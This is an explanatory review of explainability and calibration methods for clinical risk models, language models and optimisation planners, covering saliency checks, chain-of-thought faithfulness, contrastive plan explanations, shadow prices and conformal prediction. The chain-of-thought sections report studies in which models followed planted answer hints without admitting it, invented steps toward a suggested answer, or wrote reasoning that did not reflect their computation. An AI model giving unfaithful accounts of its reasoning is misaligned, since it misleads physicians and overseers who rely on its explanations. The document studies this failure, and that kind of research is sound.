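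A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for instance "the risk would fall below the threshold if lactate were 1.9 instead of 4.2". This answers the contrastive question of why this patient got an alert rather than no alert. Software finds counterfactuals by trying altered versions of the patient's record and keeping the smallest change that moves the prediction across the threshold. With NEWS2, a nurse can work out a counterfactual mentally. For example, the patient with 7 points would have had 6 if the pulse had been 110.

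Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed values. But there are usually many counterfactuals for each prediction. A lower lactate, a higher blood pressure or being 20 years younger might each be enough to change the prediction, and a physician who sees only one may think it was decisive. Developers have to choose which to show, and should leave out changes that are impossible or that never occur together in real patients.

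A true statement about the model can be false about the patient. If a nurse gives a drug that raises blood pressure to the value in the counterfactual, the predicted risk will drop below the threshold, but the infection may be as bad as before. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* includes a counterfactual analysis of borderline patients and rightly treats the results as hypotheses about the disease, not as confirmation.

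### Scrambling the network

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In a randomisation check, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, make the heat map again and compare the two. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reported that Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method that produces crisp, attractive outlines, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of a program that traces the edges in a picture without identifying what it shows.

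A map that fails this check can't be a faithful explanation, however well it outlines the lung. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, not that the red area was the one that mattered. A more demanding test is to cover the red area and run the network again. If the pneumonia score hardly drops, either the map is wrong or the network had enough evidence elsewhere. A large drop is also somewhat ambiguous, because covering part of an X-ray creates an image unlike any the network has seen.

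### When two methods disagree

Two attribution methods can explain the same prediction differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Both explanations can be correct, because the methods may measure slightly different things. In the sepsis example, crediting each input with what it adds by itself gives lactate 20 points and blood pressure 10. Removing each input from the complete record and measuring the drop gives 30 and 20, while SHAP gives 25 and 15. All three describe the model correctly, and lactate ranks first in each. With dozens of inputs, the ranking can also change, and a clinician who sees only the top three factors may get entirely different lists from different methods.

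Rahman and colleagues showed their 14 clinicians examples of this from a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early warning score. For one patient, two methods each listed three factors behind the same alert. The top factor on one list was the vital sign that actually set off the warning, but the other list didn't include it. For another patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

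The clinicians were mostly untroubled and cared more about whether the alert was accurate. Twelve said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient in light of everything else they knew. One senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, and look for the cause. This attitude is sensible for an alert that is only meant to prompt closer attention. It would be riskier for a recommendation to give a certain drug, because the reason may determine whether the drug is appropriate.

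The researchers also chose patients whose alerts were correct. On a real ward, nobody knows in advance whether an alert is correct, so disagreement between methods might be a useful warning that a prediction is unreliable. We can't tell from the interviews whether clinicians would ignore the disagreement when the alert was false.

When the clinicians did prefer one explanation, they tended to choose the one that fitted their own thinking. A neonatal doctor said one of the methods made more sense because "it fits with my ground truth". This tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. The comparison with the vital sign that set off the warning doesn't test faithfulness either, because the model made its prediction hours earlier and may have relied on something else. If it had relied mainly on how long the patient had been in hospital, which some of the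 clinicians considered uninformative, the list that looked wrong to them would have been the faithful one.

### Reasons that a language model writes after its answer

An LLM can answer first and explain afterwards. The explanation can't have influenced the answer, so it is at best an accurate report of what did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a shortcut, a kind of remembered table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

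That method correctly adds 36 and 59, but it doesn't fully describe what the model did. The same can happen with a diagnosis. An LLM trained on thousands of textbook cases can write a good justification for pneumonia whether or not the findings it mentions affected its answer. A physician can still use the justification to check whether the patient has a fever and whether fever supports the diagnosis, but can't infer from it that the model would have answered differently without the fever.

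### Reasoning that comes before the answer

LLMs can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This has a better chance of being faithful because the model uses the text it has already written to produce the next words. Barez and colleagues say that in a faithful chain, changing a step should be able to change the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, and every crucial factor should be mentioned. They also want the logic to be sound, although they accept that a chain can faithfully reflect bad reasoning.

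Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by adding a suggested answer to the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one example, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it invented steps that led to 4.

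In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their answers to medical questions mention a hint that influenced them. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others.

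A referral letter often names the diagnosis that the referring doctor suspects. If an LLM adopts that diagnosis and then justifies it from the symptoms, the physician may mistake the result for an independent second opinion. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because it used only blunt hints such as "the correct answer is B", which don't appear in patients' charts.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, since any short text has to omit most of what goes on inside a network. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and when the models had more room to write, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. These results are a good reason not to rely on the hint test alone.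 But even if the chain is only incomplete, the omission is serious for a physician, because the missing factor is the one that would have made them doubt the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested the individual steps. Each step had to quote a passage from the question, and the researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They take this as a sign that the answers didn't depend on many of the stated reasons, but exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a careful physician might not change their answer either. They also found that blacking out passages corrected wrong answers more often than it spoiled right ones. This difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT, where it depends on the eight questions that the model had originally answered wrong.

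A larger test avoids the problem of redundant clues by examining the reasoning as well as the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinically meaningful details in medical exam questions, such as the patient's age, "mild" to "severe", or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Two clinicians checked a sample and found that the original answer nearly always remained defensible. A model could therefore reasonably keep its answer, but faithful reasoning should still reflect the change. In 72.9% of cases across 11 openly available models, neither the reasoning nor the answer did. When the researchers changed a question about acute mountain sickness to chronic mountain sickness, one model still reasoned about the acute form.

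Xu and colleagues then damaged the chains by cutting them short, deleting steps or replacing a decisive word. This made almost no difference to accuracy across all 14 models in the study, including three commercial ones. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't affect the answer. This is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, since a decorative chain needn't misdescribe what did produce the answer, and it may still help a reader check that answer. The models were fairly small or old by late 2026 standards, and some of these public exam questions may have been in their training data, in which case they could have answered with little reasoning.

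Stronger models may not be easier to understand. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. A model can still write out reasoning it didn't need to find the answer, and a physician can't tell from the text whether the model needed it.

Many developers of medical AI nevertheless treat the chain as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues used an LLM to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods, and 14 of the 35 on medical AI did this. Barez and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness separately and reporting the result next to any claim that the chain explains the model. Before buying a system, a hospital could run a modest version of these tests by taking some old cases, deleting the referring doctor's suspicion or changing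 one important finding, and checking whether the reasoning and the answer change.

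## How are a route, a stock order or a schedule explained?

A patient's risk score depends on that patient's data, so an explanation can point to a reading on the chart. When an optimiser makes a plan, the reason for one choice is usually that the alternative would make another part of the plan worse. A store may receive less than it requested because another store would lose more sales without the goods, and the first store's own figures don't show this.

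The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise, and the constraints are the conditions every plan must meet. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a US retailer that moves stock between distribution centres because new supplies from overseas take 14 to 20 weeks. The objective rewards reserve stock and subtracts penalties for unmet demand and a fixed cost for shipments. The constraints include a minimum size for each transfer and a ban on transfers too close to the date of the demand. The optimiser takes the demand forecasts as given. If a centre is about to run out and the plan sends it nothing, a transfer may have been ruled out as too small or too late, or the other centres may have needed the stock more.

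A constraint is binding if the plan leaves no slack in it. Suppose a warehouse has 100 cases of a product. The north store can sell 60 of them at a profit of 3 each, and the south store can sell 70 at a profit of 2 each. The best plan sends 60 north and 40 south, for a profit of 260. The warehouse's stock and the north store's demand are binding, but the south store's demand isn't, since it could sell another 30. If the south store's manager asks why the store didn't get 50 cases, the answer is that the extra ten would have to come from the north store, which would reduce the total profit to 250.

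### Why is C not on truck 1?

Suppose two trucks hold 10 pallets each and start from different depots. Four loads need delivering: A (4 pallets), B (5), C (3) and D (4). The optimiser puts A and B on truck 1 and C and D on truck 2, at a cost of 400. The planner asks why C is not on truck 1.

Adding C would bring truck 1 to 12 pallets, so something has to move. Only three plans put C on truck 1 and keep both trucks within their limits:

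| Plan | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | A, B (9 pallets) | C, D (7 pallets) | 400 |
| Move B to make room | A, C (7 pallets) | B, D (9 pallets) | 430 |
| Move A to make room | B, C (8 pallets) | A, D (8 pallets) | 445 |
| Exchange the full loads | C, D (7 pallets) | A, B (9 pallets) | 460 |

A good answer would be: "C doesn't fit on truck 1 unless another load moves. The cheapest way to make room is to move B to truck 2, which would cost 30 more." This is a contrastive explanation, because it compares the plan with the alternative the planner had in mind. The planner can repeat it to the customer waiting for C, or decide that getting C onto truck 1 is worth the extra 30.

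A question doesn't always show which alternative the person has in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's remark that every "why" question has an implicit "rather than". If a planner wants to know why truck 1 carries A rather than C, the answer is in the third row of the table, and it is 45, not 30.

### Solving the problem again

Nobody has to write out such a table for a real fleet. The planner's demand, "C must be on truck 1", becomes an extra constraint, and the optimiser runs again. If *f* is the cost of a plan *x*, *f\** is the cost of the recommended plan, *P* is the set of plans that meet the original constraints and *Q* is the set that meets the planner's demand, the price of the demand is:

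$$\Delta=\min_{x\in P\cap Q} f(x)-f^{*}$$

Here the difference is 430 − 400 = 30. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a tool that works this way and shows how the two plans differ.

The second run can also show that no plan meets the demand, or that one does at no extra cost. If the extra cost is zero, the optimiser happened to return one of several equally good plans. There was no reason to keep C off truck 1, and the planner can use the other plan.

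Explanations of this kind avoid much of the doubt about whether heat maps and written reasons are faithful, because the program that chose the plan also calculates the cost of the alternative. But they work properly only if the program finds the best plan. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact methods are mainly practical for small and medium-sized routing problems. Larger ones usually need shortcuts, as Sökel's stock allocation did. With a shortcut, the second run may find a cheaper plan than the recommended one. It may also miss the best way of meeting the planner's demand and so overstate the cost of the planner's idea.

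### What a shadow price adds

A constraint's shadow price is how much the objective would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. In the stock example, one more case in the warehouse would go to the south store and earn 2, so the shadow price of warehouse stock is 2. If the north store could sell one more case, that case would come from the south store and earn 3 instead of 2, so the shadow price of the north store's demand is 1. More demand at the south store would not improve the objective, so its shadow price is 0.

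Re-solving answers one question at a time, while shadow prices show which limits are worth trying to change. Shadow prices hold only over a certain range. After 30 more cases, both stores would have all they can sell, so another case would add no value.

Shadow prices are much less useful when decisions are all-or-nothing, as with the trucks. A, B and C together need 12 spaces. Suppose the cheapest plan would still cost 400 if truck 1 had 11 spaces, but would cost 380 if it had 12 and could carry all three loads. One more space is then worth nothing and two are worth 20. Truck 1's limit isn't binding in the recommended plan, because one space is free. A planner who saw "not binding, shadow price 0" might conclude that the truck's size doesn't matter, although C isn't on truck 1 because it doesn't fit.

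Software can make this worse. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, found that requesting a shadow price for the same problem from different solvers (the programs that do the optimising) can produce an error message, a meaningless zero, or values that disagree. Fellahi's software reports a shadow price only when both the problem type and the solver support it, and otherwise marks it as unavailable.

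### Reasons instead of prices

A planner who is told only "It would cost 30 more" doesn't learn which rules are in the way. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) presents X-MILP, a method for finding those rules. It applies to mixed-integer linear programs, the standard form for problems in which some decisions have to be whole numbers, such as 1 or 0 for whether a load goes on a truck.

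X-MILP adds the planner's demand to the constraints, together with a requirement that the new plan be at least as good as the recommended one. If the recommended plan really is better than anything that meets the demand, these conditions can't all hold. The solver then looks for a small group of conditions that conflict, chosen so that removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. For the trucks, the group could be:

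- C is on truck 1.
- Truck 1 holds at most 10 pallets.
- Every load must be delivered.
- The total cost is at most 400.

Without the limit on truck 1, for example, the plan that costs 380 would be possible. X-MILP translates each condition into a sentence and links conditions that involve the same decisions, which produces a "graph of reasons". In a construction schedule, the sentences might state that one activity has to finish before another starts, or that three activities need the same crane on the same day.

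Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on 1,440 scheduling problems with eight types of question each. The median time to find the conflict was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem. For some auction problems, however, explaining the answer took about 20 times as long as finding it. A problem can contain several conflicting groups, so the planner may see one set of reasons when another would be equally correct. The tests measured computing time but did not check whether anyone understood the graphs.

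The price is left out on purpose, because research on how people explain things to each other suggests that causes are more helpful than numbers. That may be true in conversation, but a planner who learns that the truck is full still needs to know whether making room costs 30 or 3,000. It therefore seems best to give both the cause and the price.

In a follow-up, *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) gave the graph to an LLM and had it write the explanation. An LLM without the graph sometimes wrote that an alternative was impossible when it was only worse, or mentioned "constraints" without naming them. With the graph, the explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors.

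### Why is the route different today?

Drivers and planners often compare a recommendation with the last one they got. A driver who usually takes the bridge wants to know why the app suggests a detour today. There may be hundreds of traffic jams in the city, most of them unrelated to the detour.

In *Why is My Route Different Today?*, Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) explain a suggested route by finding the smallest set of delays that would make it the fastest even if traffic flowed freely everywhere else. In their Seattle example, the explanation is heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge, which makes the longer route along Interstate 90 faster. The driver doesn't need to hear about any other jams, because every other route would be slower even without them.

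Listing every delay along the usual route would be simpler, but it gives the driver too much to read and may not fully explain the detour, since the second-best route could be blocked too. Suppose ten streets lead to one bridge, the usual route takes 98 minutes without traffic, and the detour takes 100. If each street and the bridge are running a little over two minutes late, the delay on the bridge is enough to explain the detour, and the ten streets can be left out. Finding the smallest set of delays that explains a detour is too slow on a large road network, so the researchers use an approximation that can count part of a delay. In their experiments, the explanations were usually much shorter than those from the simpler method.

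A planner may also want to know which inputs a plan is most sensitive to. To find out, they can change the inputs slightly many times, solve the problem each time and fit a simple formula to the results, much as LIME does for a predictive model. But if each part of the plan gets its own formula, the formulas may together predict a plan that is impossible to carry out. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) gives an example in which two quantities can together use at most 10 units of a resource, but separate formulas predict quantities that would need 11.7 units.

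CLEMO fits the formulas together and penalises them when the predicted plan breaks a constraint or doesn't match the predicted cost. In tests on 40 problems about choosing items for a bag of limited capacity, it reduced violations of the capacity limit by more than 99% compared with fitting the formulas separately, while prediction error rose by about 10–12%. On a delivery problem with 16 customers and four vehicles, however, violations fell by only about 3%. Delivery routes are closer to what logistics planners deal with, so it is too early to say that CLEMO solves the problem for them.

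### Asking in ordinary language

Most planners can't write a constraint in code, so they used to send their questions to engineers. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, which uses an LLM to translate planners' questions into code. In the paper's running example, a planner at a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops asks what would happen if supplier 1 couldn't ship to roastery 2.

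1. The software adds examples of similar questions with the correct code, and sends everything to the LLM.
2. The LLM writes a line of code that sets shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2 to zero.
3. A safeguard checks the code. If the code fails, the LLM gets another chance to fix it.
4. The solver runs again with the new constraint.
5. The LLM turns the result into a short answer that compares the new plan and its cost with the old ones.

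The LLM never does the optimising. If it translates the question correctly, the numbers come from the same solver that produced the original plan.

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide with GPT-4 on five types of problem. They grouped questions that differed only in wording or in details such as the supplier's name, and counted a group as correct only if GPT-4 answered every question in it correctly. Accuracy was 93% when GPT-4 had seen ten examples from the same group, at best 84% with examples from other groups, and 59% with no examples. These figures are out of date, since current models are far better at writing code.

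Planners' questions can be ambiguous even with better models. "Can we dock this fifteen days earlier?" could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. Li and colleagues also saw code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong. A safeguard that looks for failures won't catch such code. The software could show the planner, in plain words, the constraint it added, so the planner can check whether it answered the right question.

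Microsoft uses OptiGuide to plan server deliveries to its data centres. The evidence on how well it works comes from the company itself. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025), written by a team of four that includes three Microsoft employees, reports accuracy of around 90% with GPT-4. Planners get answers in minutes instead of days, and the system saves an estimated 23% of the time they spend investigating delivery plans. It supports only the most common types of question, and planners receive a list of these. A separate tool compares each month's demand plan with the previous one and emails planners what changed, who changed it and why, a comparison that used to take them about a week.

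INFORMS (2026), the professional association that gave Microsoft its Edelman Award for the system, describes the 23% as a reduction in the delivery team's workload. That is a broader claim, because investigating plans is only part of the team's work, and the narrower version seems safer. Microsoft also says the time to fulfil an order has fallen by more than half, but this results from the whole planning system, not the explanations alone.

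### A correct answer about a wrong model

An explanation can faithfully describe an optimiser's plan and still depend on a wrong forecast. Suppose the explanation is "C doesn't fit", but the 5 pallets for load B are a forecast, and the customer ends up ordering only 3. A, B and C would then fit exactly on truck 1, and the plan that costs 380 would have been possible.

Costs can be wrong too, and some of them are judgements. In Venkatachalam's model, somebody has to set the penalty for an unmet order. If it is too low, the optimiser will leave some orders unmet, and in every contrastive explanation, serving those customers will appear "worse". Re-solving can't reveal the mistake, because the second run uses the same penalty.

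A planner can compare the assumptions behind a recommendation with what they know. This is easier if the explanation includes them, such as "based on a forecast of 5 pallets for B". The software can also check whether small changes to the inputs alter the answer. Fellahi suggests shifting a group of inputs by 1% or 5% and solving again. This would catch a plan that depends on a small error, but it would miss a much larger one, such as a forecast of 5 pallets for an order of 3, or a constraint that nobody entered. Planners sometimes override a recommendation because they know about such an error or omission, but an override doesn't prove there is one.

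### What production planners asked for

In *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) asked all 11 production planners at the German sites of a large manufacturer what they would want from a new planning system. The planners filled in a questionnaire with 31 questions, with researchers present to clarify them. It covered repairing a schedule when a delivery doesn't arrive and planning the order of future jobs each day.

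Six of the 11 planners wouldn't trust a repaired schedule without additional information, and eight wouldn't trust a daily plan without it. When asked whether they would trust the system with repairs if it had done them well in the past, none gave an unqualified yes. For repairs, all 11 would be satisfied with a description of the schedule, good scores on the measures that matter to them, and an explanation of those scores.

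They could tick several kinds of information about a proposed plan. Eight wanted to know why a plan that violates a constraint might still be the right choice, five wanted the constraints, and four wanted the assumptions. It is a little worrying that only four wanted the assumptions, since the other explanations can't reveal wrong ones. Seven wanted to see the three best plans instead of only one, which would let them make some comparisons without asking.

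Most planners also wanted to know whether the program had found its plan shortly before its time ran out, because a longer run might then find a better one. Nine wanted information about the search to fit in a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at an item on the screen, but eight asked for a detailed description of the algorithms. Perhaps they wanted the description available for reference rather than shown with every plan. One planner suggested recording the full details without displaying them.

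Eleven people at one company can't represent planners in general, and they had not yet used the system they were describing. The questionnaire also didn't compare contrastive explanations with other kinds. Still, the planners' answers are a useful warning to developers. They said that without any explanation they would check every plan themselves or ignore the system, and Heider and colleagues expect that they would need extensive training to use SHAP.

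## Where does a confidence figure come from, and when is it accurate?

A planner who has learned why load C isn't on truck 1 still has to decide how far to believe the forecasts behind the plan. A confidence figure helps with this only if it is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability *p*, a proportion *p* prove true:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat{p}=p)=p$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the stated probability, and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a ward system marks 100 alerts "80%" and 60 of those patients deteriorate, the figure is 20 points too high. You can't detect this error from a single alert, because even if the true risk were 80%, one patient in five would stay well.

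Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels of calibration. The loosest requires only that the average stated risk match the overall rate of events. The definition above is the third level. The strictest, which they call utopian, requires the stated risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. So even a well-calibrated 80% is an average across the patients who received that figure, and some of them may have a much lower risk than others.

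### Measuring the error

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into bins by their stated probability, often ten of them, and averages the gap between what the model stated and what happened:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*B<sub>m</sub>* is the group of cases in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of cases, conf is the average stated probability in the bin, and acc is the proportion that proved true. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome:

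$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose the ward system also gives 300 other patients a risk of 10%, and 30 of them deteriorate. The figure is 20 points off for a quarter of the 400 patients and accurate for the rest, so the ECE is 0.05.

Suppose a second system gives all 400 patients the overall rate, 22.5%. Its ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a nurse decide whom to check first. The first system has the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.14 compared with 0.17, because the Brier score also measures how well a system tells patients apart.

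Researchers usually measure this ability to tell cases apart with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every probability would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a model can rank patients very well even when its risk estimates are badly wrong.

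Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of two million British patients in which two models of heart disease risk had almost the same AUROC (0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

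A supermarket has sold the same ice cream for ten years, and its forecasting model gives a 50% chance of selling more than 100 tubs on Saturday, because sales depend on the weather. The model also gives 50% for a new flavour, because there are hardly any sales to learn from. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the world, and another year of sales records would barely reduce it. The uncertainty about the new flavour is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data, so a week of sales might remove most of it.

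The source of a model's uncertainty affects what a physician should do next. If a model gives a 50% probability of pneumonia because half the patients with these findings have it, another test of the patient will help. If it gives 50% because its training data contained almost nobody with this patient's immune disorder, its estimate may also be unreliable after another test, and a specialist's opinion is probably more useful. The physician can't tell which case applies from the 50% figure alone.

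Some diagnoses look uncertain only because information about the patient is missing. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe a patient with stomach pain and fever. The symptoms fit food poisoning, appendicitis and a urinary tract infection, and a doctor could narrow these down by asking about diarrhoea. They argue that a medical confidence figure should reflect whether the doctor has collected enough information, as well as whether the diagnosis is likely to be right.

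Developers can get some idea of which uncertainty is present by training an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting points or in the data they learned from. If five models all give about 50%, the data support that figure. If they give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the data don't establish it. Agreement doesn't prove that the figure is right, though, because five networks trained on the same X-rays could all have learned to rely on the word "portable".

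### Correcting a classifier's probabilities

A neural network that classifies images produces a raw score for each answer, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, a score of *z* becomes 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), so 2.2 becomes 90%. The formula does not ensure that answers given a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that advances in network design had made classifications more accurate but the probabilities less accurate.

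The remedy it recommends, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number *T*. With *T* = 2, the score of 2.2 becomes 1.1 and the probability drops from 90% to 75%. Developers choose the *T* that best fits cases they kept out of training. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, the scaling doesn't change which answer the network gives.

Temperature scaling can only spread probabilities out or squeeze them together. The same *T* that lowers 90% to 75% raises 10% to 25%, so it can't help much if a model overstates everyone's risk. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, can also move all the risks up or down. It uses an intercept and a slope, which medical researchers report as measures of calibration. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the risks are too high on average. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means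 they are too extreme.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) reports the calibration intercept and slope for a model that predicts appendicitis in children. In Regensburg the intercept was −2.9, meaning the model greatly overestimated risk. In Düsseldorf the average prediction was about right, but the slope was 0.51. Recalibration brought both measures close to their ideal values and left the ranking of patients unchanged. The paper calls this improvement "apparent", the usual term for a result measured on the data used to produce it, so the correction still needs to be tested on new patients.

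### Ranges for quantities

A stock planner needs a range more often than a probability. One way to produce a range is with quantile forecasts, each of which estimates the level that demand will stay below with a given probability. Developers train a model to make them by penalizing forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high. If the penalty per unit of error is four times as large when the forecast is too low, the best forecast is the level that demand stays below 80% of the time. Forecasts of the 10th and 90th percentiles together form an 80% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value four times out of five.

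Whether it really does is an empirical matter, since the model may have learned the percentiles badly. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using the model's past errors. To get a 90% interval, the software:

1. takes 99 past days that the model didn't train on, and records how far each forecast was from actual sales;
2. sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the 90th, say 14 units;
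3. adds 14 to tomorrow's forecast and subtracts 14 from it, so a forecast of 60 becomes 46 to 74.

If tomorrow is like the past days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%. This doesn't require the model to be good or demand to follow any particular distribution, because a poor model simply gets a wider interval. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) states the guarantee formally:

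$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

*X<sub>n+1</sub>* is the model's input for the new case, *Y<sub>n+1</sub>* is the true value, *C* is the interval, and α is the accepted miss rate, here 10%. For diagnoses, the method produces a set such as "pneumonia or heart failure" instead of an interval.

The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of the data. It also applies only on average across all cases. Suppose one day in ten has a promotion. If the interval contains actual sales on 95% of ordinary days and 45% of promotion days, the overall figure is 90% and the guarantee holds, even though the interval misses on 55% of promotion days, when the planner needs it most. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of this pattern, with too little coverage in one subgroup and too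 much in another.

A company with enough promotion days can keep a separate list of errors for them, and a hospital can do the same for a large group of patients. The hospital can't do this for a single patient, because it has no list of past errors for identical patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees for each individual are impossible without further assumptions about the data. A "90% interval" beside a patient's name therefore describes the method's record across many patients.

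### When the hospital or the market changes

Models often lose calibration when they are used somewhere new. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes an example, a model that predicts long hospital stays after repair of the aorta. At the hospital where researchers developed it, its calibration intercept was 0.005, almost the ideal value of 0. At a second hospital the intercept was 1.6, so a stated risk of 10% corresponded to a real risk of roughly 40%. The model still ranked patients well by risk. The second hospital kept its patients longer, probably because of its discharge policies or the kind of patients that other hospitals referred to it, and the model had no information about either.

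A model can also overestimate risk. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that had an AUROC of nearly 0.90 at a new site, but only 61 events occurred there for every 100 it predicted. Published studies often report the AUROC and little else, so a hospital relying on them could easily buy such a model without noticing the problem.

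Confidence figures can become inaccurate even when a hospital's patients stay the same. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a test of a model on 152 later patients. Neither the patients' characteristics nor the rate of severe thirst had changed significantly, but the stated risks were now too high on average and too extreme.

The remedy depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a decade of Polish intensive care records, separates level drift from structural drift. In level drift, everyone's risk rises or falls together, and changing the model's intercept is enough. In structural drift, the inputs matter more or less than they used to, and the model has to be refitted. Many risk factors in the Polish data had changed in importance, but the changes partly cancelled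 out, and the model's main fault in the last years was that it predicted too many deaths. Researchers in China likewise changed only the intercept to correct a model for Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the heart's arteries. The predicted complication affected 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in another.

Checking calibration properly takes more patients than many hospitals have. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. At an event rate of 2.4%, a hospital would need more than 8,000 patients to reach 200 events. A smaller hospital can at least compare the average stated risk with the overall event rate, though this comparison can be distorted when staff act on alerts. If 80 of 100 patients would have deteriorated and timely treatment prevents this in 20 of them, the records will show 60 events, and a perfectly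 calibrated model will appear to overestimate risk.

Markets change faster than hospitals. If a competitor across the road closes, last year's forecast errors are a poor guide to next week's, because the days are no longer exchangeable. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that intervals contain the actual outcome less often than they should when outcomes become more variable over time, and more often when outcomes become less variable. Retailers can see this quickly from their daily sales, but sales understate demand when shelves are empty, so an interval that fits past sales perfectly may still be too low for demand.

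### How sure is a language model?

There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from an LLM. The user can ask for one, which gives the model's stated confidence. A developer can read the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, which are the words and pieces of words it produces one at a time. Or someone can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

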